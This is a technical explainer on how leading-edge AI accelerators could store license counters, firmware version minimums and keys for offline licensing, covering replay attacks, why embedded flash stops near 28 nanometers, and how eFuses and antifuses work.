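# Non-volatile storage for counters and keys on leading-edge logic chips

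## What a chip must remember when the power is off

Non-volatile memory keeps its contents without power. A chip that enforces rules about its own use needs a small amount of it for facts that have to last from one session to the next, such as the chip's identity and the oldest software version it may still run. Small microcontrollers usually keep these facts in flash memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. The manufacturing processes behind today's AI accelerators (processors built for training and running AI models, such as data-center GPUs) do not offer that kind of flash, so designers have to store the facts some other way or store fewer of them.

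An accelerator might be designed to run only with a license, a signed message that permits one particular chip to do a stated amount of work. The owner loads license number 5, which allows a week of computing, and the chip stops when the week is over. The owner then turns the power off and on and loads license number 5 again. The signature is still valid, and the license still names the right chip. If the chip recorded the past week only in ordinary working memory, it lost that record when the power went off, so it runs for another week. The owner can then repeat the process for a third.

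This is a replay attack, in which someone presents an old but genuine message as if it were current. The signature does not help, because it is still valid. The chip must record that it has already used license 5, in memory that survives a power cut and that the owner cannot restore to an earlier state. The simplest such record is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can only increase.

Chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, but here the users themselves may be the attackers, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). These users have physical access to the chip and control its power supply, so it matters a good deal whether the record is stored on the die, the single piece of silicon that carries the chip's circuits, or in a separate component connected by a wire. The types of memory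 that can be built on the die depend on the process node, or generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are labeled in nanometers, though the label no longer measures any one feature. The leading-edge nodes, the newest in volume production, are currently those of about 5 nanometers and below.

### Offline licensing, step by step

Under offline licensing, an AI chip stops working unless its owner supplies an up-to-date license from a regulator, which the chip can check without a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to the firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. Each license is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the ID of the chip it is for and a license number. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the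 signature with the matching public key.

None of this means much if the owner can run different firmware. The first check therefore falls to the root of trust, the small circuit and fixed code whose checks all later checks depend on. (Caliptra, which the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance publishes, is one such design.) It lets the chip start only if the manufacturer has signed the firmware. The firmware then looks for a license, both at start-up and whenever the current allowance runs out, and goes through these steps:

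1. It compares the device ID in the license with the chip's own ID. Without this check one license could serve thousands of chips.
2. It compares the license number with the largest number that the chip has accepted so far. The new number must be larger.
3. It checks that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance) and that the signature matches both the message and the regulator's public key.
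4. It records the license number in secure non-volatile memory.
5. It adds the allowance to the usage meter, and the chip starts work. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next license.

If no license passes, the chip reports an error and computes nothing.

The order of the last two steps matters. If the power fails between them, the owner loses a license. If the steps were reversed, a well-timed power cut would leave the chip with no record of a license it had already begun to use.

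Because the numbers only rise, the chip can store the largest one and discard the rest. Prepaid electricity meters use a similar method. Each payment token carries a 24-bit identifier that counts the minutes from a base date to when the token was issued, and the meter uses it to check whether it has already accepted that token. The identifier lasts about 31 years, according to *Token Identifier (TID)*, a page from the STS Association, the body behind the metering standard. With a base date of 1993, it ran out on 24 November 2024, and the STS Association warned that meters would reject every later token as old unless they first received special tokens to reset their memory. A license counter must also be large enough to last the life of the chip.

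Chip licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses that unlock processor features. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a driver writes each license into non-volatile memory for the processor, and the processor's hardware validates the license against a certificate from an earlier step.

In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware also protects the key. But firmware from before the licensing scheme also has a genuine signature, and an owner could load it to run the chip without a license. Petrie prevents this with anti-rollback, in which the hardware stores a minimum version number and the chip rejects any firmware below it. Someone has to raise that minimum when the licensing firmware is first installed, and Petrie would have the chip confirm the new value in a signed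 report. So the scheme already depends on a second number that the owner must not be able to lower.

In this design, the usage meter is reset when the power goes off, and whatever remains of the current license is lost. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which at an assumed 1 to 2 gigahertz is about 6 to 12 days of continuous running, so an owner who shuts down at a random moment loses 3 to 6 days on average. This is wasteful but safe, since the loss always falls on the owner. A regulator could reduce the loss by issuing smaller licenses, but it would have to issue more license numbers. Five years of continuous running would take roughly 160 to 320 licenses of the example size, or more than 1,800 daily ones. To keep the remainder through a shutdown, the chip would need non-volatile memory that it can rewrite but outsiders cannot.

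### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Ordinary flash on the circuit board would hold the license number through a power cut, but the owner can write to it. Petrie notes that having the chip sign the record with a secret key stops only crude changes. Before using license 5, the owner can copy the flash, in which the highest number is 4, and then write the copy back after using up the license. The restored record has the chip's own valid signature and the number 4, so the chip accepts license 5 again.

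A stored value may need three properties. Secrecy means that unauthorized parties cannot read the value. Integrity means that they cannot change it without detection. Freshness means that the value the chip reads is the last one it wrote. Encryption gives secrecy and a signature gives integrity, but neither ensures freshness, because the owner's copy of the old record still decrypts and has a valid signature.

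*How to Build a Trusted Database System on Untrusted Storage* (Maheshwari, Vingralek and Shapiro, 2000) describes a consumer who saves a copy of the payment records on a device, buys some digital goods, and then restores the copy, which erases the record of those payments. The system it proposes needs two pieces of trusted storage, of perhaps 16 bytes each. One holds a secret key and never changes. The other need not be secret, but only trusted programs may write to it. A counter that cannot go down can take the place of this second piece. Everything else can be stored on an ordinary disk.

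*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes how a protected program can use a counter to detect old copies of its data. Each time the program saves data outside the trusted environment, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the protected record. When it loads a record, it compares the value inside with the counter, and an old copy has a lower value. Keeping a fingerprint of the latest record in working memory would not be enough, because the fingerprint is lost at a restart, when the program needs it. If the machine crashes after updating only the counter or only the record, the mismatch can be mistaken for tampering.

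This method shrinks the trusted memory to a single number but does not eliminate it. Recent work still relies on such memory. *Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (2026), which deals with reprogrammable chips in shared data centers, proves that old authentication messages are useless to an attacker if trusted persistent storage holds the freshness data across power cycles. Its threat model excludes loss or rollback of that data.

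Proposals for verifying agreements on AI development have the same need, since a chip's report of how much it computed last month is of little use if a restart can erase the record. O'Gara and colleagues list secure memory as a separate component. Its contents must survive a loss of power and resist alteration, and ideally only one designated part of the chip can read or write them. In their view, ordinary configuration storage on a chip nearly qualifies, but verification requires more frequent rewriting and stricter security, which account for most of the difficulty. The need remains in more recent proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds firmware-based offline licensing in three of eight proposals for international agreements. The closest 2026 statement about the hardware itself is in a draft security standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati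 and colleagues, 2026), which calls for accelerators with a root of trust, an identity built into the hardware and secure key storage. However, the draft is mainly concerned with the theft of AI models, and its summary of accelerator features includes no counter.

### Four kinds of stored state

The data a licensed chip must keep differ most in how often they change, which largely determines what types of memory can store them.

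| Stored fact | Changes over the chip's life | Secret? | Unalterable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and identity | Written once | Private and shared keys only | Yes |
| Minimum firmware version | A few dozen | No | Yes, except to rise |
| Last license number | Tens to thousands | No | Yes, except to rise |
| Usage meter | Millions or more | No | Yes, except to record work |

Only some of the keys and identity data are confidential. The owner has to be able to read the device ID in order to request a license. The regulator's public key is not secret either, and Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, counts it as an advantage that a chip which only checks signatures contains nothing for an attacker to extract. The public key must still be protected from alteration, because an owner who could replace it with their own could sign their own licenses. The private key with which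 a chip signs reports about itself must be both kept secret and protected from alteration. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a chip that proves its location by answering timed messages. An owner who extracts the key can load it onto a chip somewhere else, which will then answer in place of the first.

The minimum firmware version changes rarely, because a new release need not raise it. In the CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, written for Caliptra, version 10 can ship with a minimum of 7, and the device will then still accept versions 7 to 9. The specification sets aside between 32 and 128 one-time fuse bits for most of these minimums, with at least one bit for every raise, and its developers expect few devices to run out. On Nvidia's H100 accelerator, a separate security chip on the board provides the rollback protection. MITRE, which maintains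 a public catalog of hardware and software weaknesses, warns that an attacker who lowers the version can bring back old firmware, and one who raises it can block future upgrades. The number need not be secret, but the chip must control who can raise it as well as prevent anyone from lowering it.

The license number goes up with each new license, so how fast it rises depends on how long a license lasts. Monthly licenses use 60 numbers in five years and weekly ones about 260; for daily licenses Petrie allows 2,000 steps. If the number has to fit into the fuse bits left on an existing chip, perhaps tens or hundreds, they limit how short the licenses can be. Keeping the number secret would be a drawback, since a regulator may want to see it before issuing more licenses, as evidence that the owner is using them and not stockpiling them. As with the firmware version, an unauthorized increase does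 damage too, because someone who raised the number to its maximum would leave a chip that no license could ever unlock. A chip can do without a stored license number only if it requests a new authorization each time it starts.

A usage meter that counts clock cycles changes a billion times a second or more, but the chip can count in working memory and save the total to non-volatile memory now and then. Saving once a second comes to about 158 million writes in five years, and once a minute to 2.6 million. Flash is slow to write and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving at regular intervals, such as once an hour (about 44,000 writes in five years), and adding a capacitor that stores enough charge to save the last value when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power 59 minutes into every hour-long interval, and none of the work would be counted. The chip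 could instead round the total up at each start, so that the owner bears any loss from a power cut.

A chip can track an allowance that falls with use and rises with each new license by storing two totals, the work licensed and the work done, and stopping when they are equal. Both totals only increase, so each can be kept in a monotonic counter. Neither has to be secret for the scheme to work, though an owner may prefer that competitors not see them. The counters already in accelerators are not suitable as they are. Users can reset them, and Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that they are accessible through firmware because they were designed for debugging.

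O'Gara and colleagues name flash as a likely candidate for a counter that must keep its value through a power cut. Flash would be an easy choice on a microcontroller, but AI accelerators are made on nodes below about 7 nanometers, as Petrie notes, and on-die flash is not available at those nodes.

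## Why embedded flash stops at about 28 nanometers

Embedded flash, built on the same die as the logic, stores each bit as charge in a transistor. Chipmakers sell it on process nodes down to 28 nanometers, and in some cases 22. The boundary at 28 nanometers is partly physical but mostly commercial. The voltage that writes a cell can't be lowered much further, and the insulator that holds the charge in can't be made much thinner. But Renesas, a Japanese maker of microcontrollers, had a working flash array on a 16/14-nanometer process in 2017 and appears never to have sold it.

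### How a flash cell stores a bit

A transistor on a logic chip is a switch. Its gate is an electrode above the silicon, separated from the channel underneath by a thin insulator. Current flows through the channel when the gate voltage reaches a level called the threshold voltage. In a flash cell this threshold is adjustable, and its level represents the bit.

*Flash Memory Cells* (Pavan, Bez and colleagues, 1997) describes the standard design. The cell is a transistor with a second gate, the floating gate, between the normal one (the control gate) and the channel. Insulator surrounds the floating gate, so electrons on it stay there. Their negative charge counteracts the voltage on the control gate, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to turn on. This threshold voltage rises by Q/C, where Q is the amount of negative charge on the floating gate and C is the capacitance between the two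 gates. To read the cell, a circuit sets the control gate to a voltage between the low and high thresholds. Current flows only if the floating gate is empty.

Charge-trap flash stores electrons in defects in a film of silicon nitride, between two layers of oxide, instead of on a floating gate. Because a floating gate conducts, a single leak in the insulator can drain all its charge. A leak drains only the nearby charge from nitride, which conducts poorly (Keeney, *Dielectric Scaling Challenges and Approaches in Floating Gate Non-Volatile Memories*).

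There are two ways to move electrons through the insulator. In hot-electron injection, a strong field along the channel speeds them up until a few have enough energy to get over the insulator's barrier. In tunneling, a strong field across the insulator makes the barrier so narrow that electrons pass through it. The standard cell fills its floating gate with hot electrons and empties it by tunneling, while some charge-trap cells use tunneling for both. A circuit can fill one cell at a time but empties a whole block together.

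### Why the write voltage does not shrink

When a circuit writes a cell by tunneling, the electrons have to cross within about a millisecond. They must then stay put for ten years, more than 100 billion times as long. One insulator can serve for both because the tunneling current depends very steeply on the electric field:

J = A · E² · exp(−B/E)

J is the current per unit area, E is the field, and A and B are constants that depend on the materials. On Pavan and colleagues' curve, raising the field from 0.7 to 1 volt per nanometer increases the current by about seven orders of magnitude. Keeney, who worked at Intel, puts the field at about 1 volt per nanometer during fast writing and 0.1 to 0.3 during storage.

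The write voltage is this field multiplied by the thickness of the insulator, so an oxide of 8 nanometers needs about 8 volts across it. The circuit has to supply more than that, because only part of the voltage on the control gate reaches the floating gate. If that share is 60 percent (an assumed figure), the control gate needs about 13 volts. Leading-edge logic runs below 1 volt, so the chip needs a charge pump, which makes a higher voltage on the die from the normal supply, and transistors that can survive that voltage.

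A thinner oxide would lower the voltage in proportion. But writing at 1 volt would require an oxide 1 nanometer thick, and the stored electrons would escape through it almost at once. Pavan and colleagues estimate that even a large, old-fashioned cell can lose fewer than five electrons a day if it must last ten years. They put the lower limit for the oxide at 6 nanometers, since electrons cross anything thinner even when the field is weak. In practice they expect 7 to 8 nanometers, because every write damages the oxide slightly, leaving defects that let electrons cross in shorter steps. A cell therefore leaks more as it is rewritten. Keeney also gives 8 nanometers as the practical limit, and adds that the industry's 2001 roadmap had become more cautious about going below it.

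Engineers have nonetheless made memories with thinner oxides. Standard logic processes include some transistors with a thicker insulator for the higher-voltage signals that enter and leave the chip. *Scaling tunneling oxide to 50Å in floating-gate logic NVM at 65nm* (2007) describes floating-gate cells that use this insulator as the tunnel oxide and need no extra manufacturing steps. The insulator is 5 nanometers thick in a 65-nanometer process. *Floating-Gate Nonvolatile Memory With Ultrathin 5-nm Tunnel Oxide* (2008) reports good retention in several foundries' processes, from 0.25 micrometers down to 65 nanometers, with oxides as thin as 4.8 nanometers. It also reports tests of differential cells, which store each bit as the difference between two cells.

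This is possible because the memory needs so few bits. If one cell in a million leaks, a memory of 100 million cells has about 100 bad ones, but a memory of 1,000 cells will almost certainly have none. The usual limit on oxide thickness comes from large memories, so it does not rule out a license counter with 2,000 steps, which fits in 11 bits. The harder problem is that the method relies on an oxide the process already provides. The 5-nanometer oxide is made for input/output transistors that run at 2.5 volts. On newer nodes these transistors commonly run at 1.8 volts or less. At 1.8 volts, the same field implies an oxide of about 3.6 nanometers, well under the 6 nanometers at which direct leakage starts.

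### Fitting the cell into a newer process

Since the write voltage stays the same, the circuits that handle it stay large. *Embedded 28-nm Charge-Trap NVM Technology* (Kouznetsov, 2017) shows that the memory maker Cypress had kept its write voltage constant since the 65-nanometer node, although the cells got smaller. *Role of Non-Volatile Memories in Automotive and IoT Markets* (Tiwari) reports that the charge pumps and high-voltage switches generally do not shrink from node to node, and that most of the saving in area comes from the cell array and the digital control circuits. Tiwari worked for Silicon Storage Technology (SST), a Microchip subsidiary that licenses flash designs to other manufacturers. A microcontroller with several megabytes of flash can spread the pump's area over many cells, but in a memory of a few hundred bits, the pump and switches would take up most of the space.

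At around 28 nanometers, manufacturers also replaced the polysilicon gates of logic transistors with metal, and the silicon dioxide insulator beneath them with "high-k" materials, which give the gate the same control over the channel at a greater thickness. In a common version of the process, the factory builds dummy gates out of polysilicon, buries them in insulator and polishes the surface flat until their tops show. It then removes the dummies, fills the holes with metal and polishes again. A floating-gate cell has one gate on top of another, so it stands taller than the dummies, and the polishing would destroy it. *Embedded NVM in a HKMG process* (Cheek and Baker, 2015), a patent from the chipmaker Freescale, proposes a flatter cell that stays under a protective film while the metal goes in.

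High-temperature manufacturing steps also cause problems. A transistor's threshold depends on dopants, impurity atoms added to the silicon, and heat makes these atoms drift toward the surface of the channel. A small cell contains so few of them that chance differences in their number and position give neighboring cells noticeably different thresholds, which makes a 0 harder to tell from a 1. In *Scalable SONOS based embedded non-volatile memory technology*, Cypress engineers Ramkumar, Prabhakar and Kapre describe their countermeasures at 28 nanometers. They used less heat after building the storage layers, put heavier dopants such as indium deeper in the silicon, and added carbon to slow the drift. They also made the high-k material part of the cell's upper insulator and used the metal as the cell's gate. Metal gates therefore made flash more complicated at 28 nanometers but did not prevent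 it.

Logic processes next changed the shape of the transistor. From the 16/14-nanometer generation on, they use FinFETs, in which the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon and the gate covers it on three sides. A floating-gate cell is hard to build around a fin. On recent nodes the fins stand only about 20 nanometers apart. Tunnel oxide 8 nanometers thick on the facing sides of two fins would fill 16 of those nanometers, and the insulator between the floating gate and the control gate needs about 12 more, by the limit that Pavan and colleagues report. Spacing the fins further apart would make the cells larger. A charge-trap cell adapts more easily because its storage layer is a film on the surface of the silicon and can follow the shape of the fin. The IEEE Circuits and Systems Society's *Overview of Embedded Nonvolatile Memories for Automotive and IoT Applications*, the abstract of a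 talk, describes floating-gate flash as limited beyond 28 nanometers by its structure and charge-trap flash as potentially scalable to FinFETs.

### What the extra masks cost

A photomask carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, and each extra mask adds coating, exposure and etching steps. Sam Geha, who ran the memory division at Cypress, said in 2018 in Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* that flash generally adds 8 to 12 or 13 masks to a logic process at 40 nanometers and 9 to 18 at 28.

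The range is wide because the cells differ. Cypress's charge-trap cell for consumer and industrial chips needed only five extra masks at 28 nanometers, according to Kouznetsov. GlobalFoundries and Microchip say their 28-nanometer floating-gate version of SST's design needs 10, including the masks for 5-volt transistors. They call it the lowest-cost version of that design on a 28-nanometer metal-gate process.

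StorageNewsletter's *Emerging NVMs Reaffirm Potential*, which reports analysis by the market research firm Yole, says 28-nanometer flash takes about 40 masks, apparently including those for the logic. If 10 of the 40 are for the memory, flash adds a third to the masks the logic alone would need. The analysts describe a consensus that flash could end at 28 or 22 nanometers because of economic barriers rather than scaling limits.

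Tiwari told Semiconductor Engineering that mask counts are a poor way to compare the cost of memories. *11 Myths About Floating-Poly Embedded Flash* (Tiwari, 2016) argues that a buyer should also count lost yield, field returns and the area that error correction takes up. SST's floating-gate cell needs more masks than its charge-trap rivals, so the company had an interest in saying this, but the argument is fair for a microcontroller. It matters little for an accelerator. The factory has to perform the extra steps on the whole wafer, however little of it is flash, so an accelerator that used flash only for an 11-bit license number would have nearly the same added cost per wafer as a chip with megabytes of it.

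### The FinFET flash that did not reach the market

Renesas had already built flash cells on fins when Geha said of flash, in the 2018 article, "You cannot integrate them with finFETs." The company announced the cells, which it called the world's first of their kind, in December 2016 (Renesas, 2016). They used a charge-trap design for the 16/14-nanometer generation. The tips of the fins concentrate the electric field, which wears out the cell, so the engineers raised the write voltage in small steps. The cells survived 250,000 rewrites and could still hold data for ten years or more. *First Demonstration of FinFET Split-Gate MONOS for High-Speed and Highly-Reliable Embedded Flash* (Tsuda, Kawashima and colleagues, 2017) also reports that the fins reduced the variation in threshold from cell to cell.

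Variation grows with the number of cells, so a few working cells don't show that a large array will work. A year later, Renesas' *Significant progress towards achieving large-capacity Flash memories* (2017) reported that a large array worked too, with data retention of at least ten years at 160°C. The company planned memories of more than 100 megabytes and aimed for practical use in 2023.

There is no sign that Renesas's FinFET version of embedded flash ever went into production. Electronic Design's *MRAM Micro Sports AI Accelerator* (2025) reports that a new high-end microcontroller Renesas released in 2025 uses a 22-nanometer process and MRAM, a magnetic memory, instead of flash. Flash was technically possible at that node, but Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Renesas Adds Two New MCU Groups to Blazing Fast RA8 Series*, which covers two further groups of chips made with the same process,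 lists lower manufacturing cost among MRAM's advantages over flash. Cost is a likely reason for dropping the FinFET version, but this is an inference, because Renesas does not seem to have explained the decision publicly.

The Renesas results show that flash on fins is possible at 16/14 nanometers, but they are weaker evidence for the nodes that accelerators use. At 5 nanometers the fins are closer together. At 2 nanometers TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has moved to "nanosheet" transistors, whose gate completely surrounds the channel. A storage film would have to fit into the narrow gaps between the sheets.

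### Why processor makers did not ask for it

Embedded flash has always lagged behind leading-edge logic. In 2016, Tiwari put the gap at about two generations and attributed it mainly to demand. Manufacturers built FinFET processes for graphics processors and other high-performance chips, which did not need flash on the die. A microcontroller runs its program straight from flash, so it benefits from having flash close by. A large processor copies its software into working memory at startup, and can load it from an ordinary flash chip on the circuit board.

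The microcontroller makers that wanted flash were in no hurry to leave older nodes. Jim Handy, a memory analyst, told Semiconductor Engineering that the highest-volume microcontrollers tended to use 90- and 130-nanometer processes and that many would not need FinFETs for a long time. In the same article, Tiwari said SST had put no significant research effort into FinFET flash, "as there is no customer demand yet". Handy said GlobalFoundries planned to use MRAM on anything with a FinFET.

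Carmakers were the most likely exception, since their software was growing quickly. But Semiconductor Engineering quotes Tiwari's estimate that even if flash qualified on a 16/14-nanometer process by 2022, cars would not get microcontrollers that used it until 2026. Those chips would also be much more expensive to make because they would need a FinFET process, and a carmaker could instead buy a processor without flash and put a separate memory chip next to it. A licensed AI accelerator would be an unusual use of embedded flash, because it needs the newest logic but only a few bytes of rewritable memory.

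### Where flash stands in 2026

Earlier forecasts of the end of embedded flash were wrong. Tiwari recalls the common view around 2006 that it would not get below 90 nanometers. Contract manufacturers still offered nothing smaller in 2012, but by 2016 many were close to having it at 28 nanometers.

The boundary has held for longer this time. LaPedus's *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Technology Symposium* puts the most advanced microcontrollers with flash at 28 or 22 nanometers in 2025, and describes flash at those nodes as close to its physical limits. Flash is still in commercial use there. TechInsights' *T1-2024 Emerging and Embedded Memory Briefing* (2024) identifies TSMC's 28-nanometer flash in chips from Renesas and NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. According to Microchip's *SST and UMC Announce Immediate Availability of 28nm SuperFlash® Gen 4* (2026), the company and the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC have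 released a new version for cars that can be rewritten more than 100,000 times and needs fewer added masks than other foundries' equivalents. They suggest it to customers who are still at 40 nanometers. Nine years after the first FinFET flash cells, companies are still working to make flash cheaper at 28 nanometers.

For its S32K5 car microcontroller, NXP skipped 28 nanometers and moved from flash at 40 nanometers to MRAM on a 16-nanometer FinFET process, according to All About Circuits' *NXP Rolls Out Automotive MCU for Zonal SDVs, Leveraging MRAM* (2025). David Vieira of NXP told the publication, "There's no flash technology at 16 nanometers, essentially." Given the Renesas prototype, he probably meant that none is commercially available.

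TSMC is also moving from embedded flash to MRAM and resistive memory, which stores a bit as a change in a material's resistance, according to *Dr. Y.J. Mii on TSMC Technology Leadership in 2026* (Nenni, 2026), a summary of a talk by the company's co-chief operating officer. In 2025, according to LaPedus, TSMC was still researching and developing both at 7 nanometers and below.

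## How eFuses and antifuses store a permanent bit

Leading-edge processes have no flash, but they do have one-time-programmable (OTP) memory, a cruder kind of non-volatile memory. Every bit starts at 0, and a circuit can permanently change it to 1 by damaging a tiny part of the chip. In an eFuse, a strong current pulls a thin conductor apart, and its resistance rises. In an antifuse, a high voltage breaks through a thin insulator, which then conducts. An owner can copy the contents but cannot write an old copy back, so OTP memory offers the freshness that ordinary flash on the circuit board lacks.

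Both eFuses and antifuses can use materials that a standard logic process already provides, so they avoid the extra masks that make flash expensive. Chipmakers use antifuses to store small amounts of data such as serial numbers, keys and factory adjustments, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025).

### Writing and reading an eFuse

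A fuse cell consists of a narrow conducting link in series with a transistor. To write a 1, the circuit turns on the transistor and drives a large current, up to tens of milliamperes, through the link. The current heats the link, and the moving electrons push its atoms along, a process called electromigration. This opens a gap in the hot, narrow link within microseconds, though it takes years to damage ordinary wiring.

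Older fuses have a polysilicon link coated with a silicide, a compound of silicon and a metal. The silicide conducts much better than the polysilicon, so it carries most of the current and most of the damage happens there. Once the silicide has moved away from part of the link, the current has to cross bare polysilicon, so a blown fuse still conducts, but less well. Zonenberg and colleagues cite a measured rise in resistance from 150 ohms to more than 3,000.

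Engineers have proposed several mechanisms for how these fuses blow, including recrystallization, melting and vaporization, and electromigration. *Blowing of Polysilicon Fuses* (Lee, Fowler and colleagues, 2011) combines some of these in one model. Its three parts calculate the link's resistance from its temperature and shape, the heating and melting of the link and its surroundings, and the flow of material until the link pinches off. In this model, the material moves toward the cathode (the negative end), whereas Zonenberg and colleagues describe silicide collecting at the anode. The difference may come from the materials, but it does not affect the stored bit because a gap opens either way.

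To read the fuse, a circuit passes a much smaller current through it and compares the resulting voltage with a reference. At an assumed 0.1 milliamperes, an intact fuse of 150 ohms gives 15 millivolts and a blown one of 3,000 ohms gives 300 millivolts, so a reference of about 100 millivolts separates them. The reading current must stay small because a large one would gradually damage intact fuses. A stricter test, called a margin read, raises the reference so that a poorly blown fuse fails. The chip can run it right after a write to check that the bit is likely to last.

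### From polysilicon to metal

*A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes a 4-kilobit array of IBM's silicide fuses at 65 nanometers. Each cell measured 6.2 square micrometers, and the array was more than ten times as dense as traditional fuse circuits. Writing a bit took 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts, and the fuses added no cost to the manufacturing process.

When chipmakers switched to metal gates, they lost the polysilicon layer that had served as the fuse, so they made the fuse out of metal instead. *A Look at Metal eFuses* (Gibb, 2015) reports that TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they work, first saw metal fuses in Intel's 32-nanometer Westmere processors from about 2009.

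Switching to metal fuses also saved space, because a metal fuse can sit on top of its transistor rather than beside it, as a polysilicon fuse does. *A 4 kb Metal-Fuse OTP-ROM Macro* (Kulkarni, Chen and colleagues, 2010) gives a cell area of 1.37 square micrometers for Intel's 32-nanometer version and a write pulse of 2 volts for 1 microsecond. The array can operate on a supply as low as 0.5 volts. Intel's conference abstract on the same memory, *High-Density 3-D Metal-Fuse PROM featuring 1.37um2 1T1R Bit Cell*, reports that every write succeeded with that pulse.

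| Process | Fuse | Cell area (square micrometers) | Write voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 65 nm | Silicide | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| Intel, 32 nm | Metal | 1.37 | 2 |
| Intel, 22 nm, high-density | Metal | 2.05 | 2.2 |
| Intel, 22 nm, low-voltage | Metal | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| Intel, 14 nm | Metal | 0.9 | Tuned separately for factory and field |

*A High-Density Metal-Fuse Technology* (Kulkarni, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes two fuse cells that Intel offered at 22 nanometers. The smaller one needs 2.2 volts, while the other is eight times as large but needs only 1.6. The fuse and its transistor share the supply voltage, so at a lower voltage the transistor presumably has to be much wider to pass the same current. The larger cell's advantage is that a simple circuit on the die can supply its voltage. Intel showed this with a charge pump that doubles a 1-volt supply, less some losses.

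The 14-nanometer cell is the smallest in the table. *A 0.9-μ² 1T1R Bit Cell in 14-nm High-Density Metal Fuse Technology* (Chen, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2017) reports that with spare bits, nearly 100 percent of units can be written successfully. The cells fill a little over half of the array's area, and the supporting circuits fill the rest.

The cell shrank by only a third between 32 and 14 nanometers, whereas two generations of logic scaling would normally cut area by about three quarters. This is probably because the transistor has to stay large enough to carry the write current. The area is still trivial for a license counter. Two thousand of the 14-nanometer cells, with their share of the supporting circuits, would occupy about 0.003 square millimeters on an accelerator die of several hundred square millimeters.

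### A power supply for writing in the field

In the factory, test equipment supplies the voltage that blows the fuses. A licensed chip has to blow more of them for years afterward inside a customer's computer, where only the circuit board or the chip itself can supply the voltage. Hutchins, Li and colleagues described Intel's solution in the 2022 paper *A High Output Power 1V Charge Pump and Power Switch*. They built it on Intel 4, a leading-edge process whose metal fuses need 1.6 to 2.1 volts and tens of milliamperes for each write.

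The simplest option would be to take the voltage from the circuit board and switch it on and off on the die. But other parts of the chip share that supply, so the designers could not set it to the voltage at which the most fuses blow properly. The board would usually also have to turn on its supplies in a certain order, or the high voltage could damage transistors. Earlier pumps on the die avoided these problems, but some had a single stage and no feedback, which left little room to adjust the voltage. Others relied on transistors with thick insulators, which do not fit a process optimized for fast logic.

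A charge pump raises voltage by moving charge between capacitors. It charges a capacitor to 1 volt and then lifts the capacitor's lower plate to 1 volt, which puts the upper plate at 2 volts. A second stage can add another volt. Intel needs both stages because the output sags when a fuse draws current and because the input may be below 1 volt. But when little current flows, two stages produce about 3 volts, more than the process can tolerate.

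Intel therefore put the pump in a feedback loop. A regulator compares a fraction of the output with a reference and adjusts the voltage that feeds the pump. It controls both of the pump's inputs, since controlling only one would not allow the full range of 1.6 to 2.1 volts. The loop protects the transistors and lets engineers choose the best voltage for the fuses.

The designers reduced ripple in the output by running the pump at more than 1 gigahertz and splitting it into eight parallel parts. They avoided the large capacitor that power circuits usually use to smooth their output, partly because the type of capacitor available on the process has reliability problems at the write voltage. When the output reaches the right level, a "power-good" signal turns on, and the firmware checks it as it prepares to write.

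A switch connects the fuses to the pump for writing and to the normal supply for reading, and disconnects them from both when they are idle. This switch lets one pump serve up to 48K fuses, which then take up as much as 43.8 percent of the total area.

In Intel's measurements, more than 99.9 percent of bits wrote successfully from −40 to 125 °C, with an input as low as 0.95 volts. Every unit that passed its reset also completed the writing and a margin read at −40, 30 and 125 °C. These results show that a leading-edge chip can write its own fuses from an ordinary logic supply, though a write could still fail occasionally. If exactly 99.9 percent of writes succeeded, a counter that wrote 2,000 bits over its life would have about two failures, so it would need spare bits.

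### Writing and reading an antifuse

An antifuse starts as two conductors with a thin insulator between them. Early versions used a special layer among the chip's wiring, which took extra manufacturing steps. Modern ones use the insulator under a transistor's gate, which every logic chip already has.

Zonenberg and colleagues describe a cell from Synopsys, which licenses ready-made circuit blocks to chipmakers. The cell has one gate over two thicknesses of insulator. Over most of the channel the insulator is thick, as in an input/output transistor. At one end of the channel is a patch of the thin insulator from the chip's fast logic. Two sets of wires cross the array: each word line connects the gates in a row, and each bit line connects the cells in a column. A write goes as follows:

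1. A charge pump on the die raises the word line to a high voltage.
2. The circuit ties the bit line of the chosen cell to ground.
3. The thick part of the cell turns on like a normal transistor and connects the channel to ground.
4. The full voltage now falls across the thin patch, which breaks down. The thick insulator withstands it.

To read the cell, the circuit raises the word line again, to a lower voltage, and pulls the bit line weakly toward ground. If the patch is intact, no current gets from the gate to the channel, and the bit line stays low. If the patch has broken, current flows through it and along the channel, and the bit line goes high.

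Breaking through a gate oxide 2 nanometers thick takes about 6 volts, according to a catalog entry at Design & Reuse, a directory of licensable chip designs. That is a field of 3 volts per nanometer, three times the field that writes a flash cell. Zonenberg and colleagues cite a range of 6 to 10.5 volts for antifuses in general.

Unlike a flash cell, an antifuse stores no charge. Its insulator no longer has to insulate after the write, and in an unwritten cell it only has to withstand the read voltage. Designers can therefore make the insulator far thinner than the 6-nanometer limit for flash, so antifuses have been built on more advanced logic nodes than flash has.

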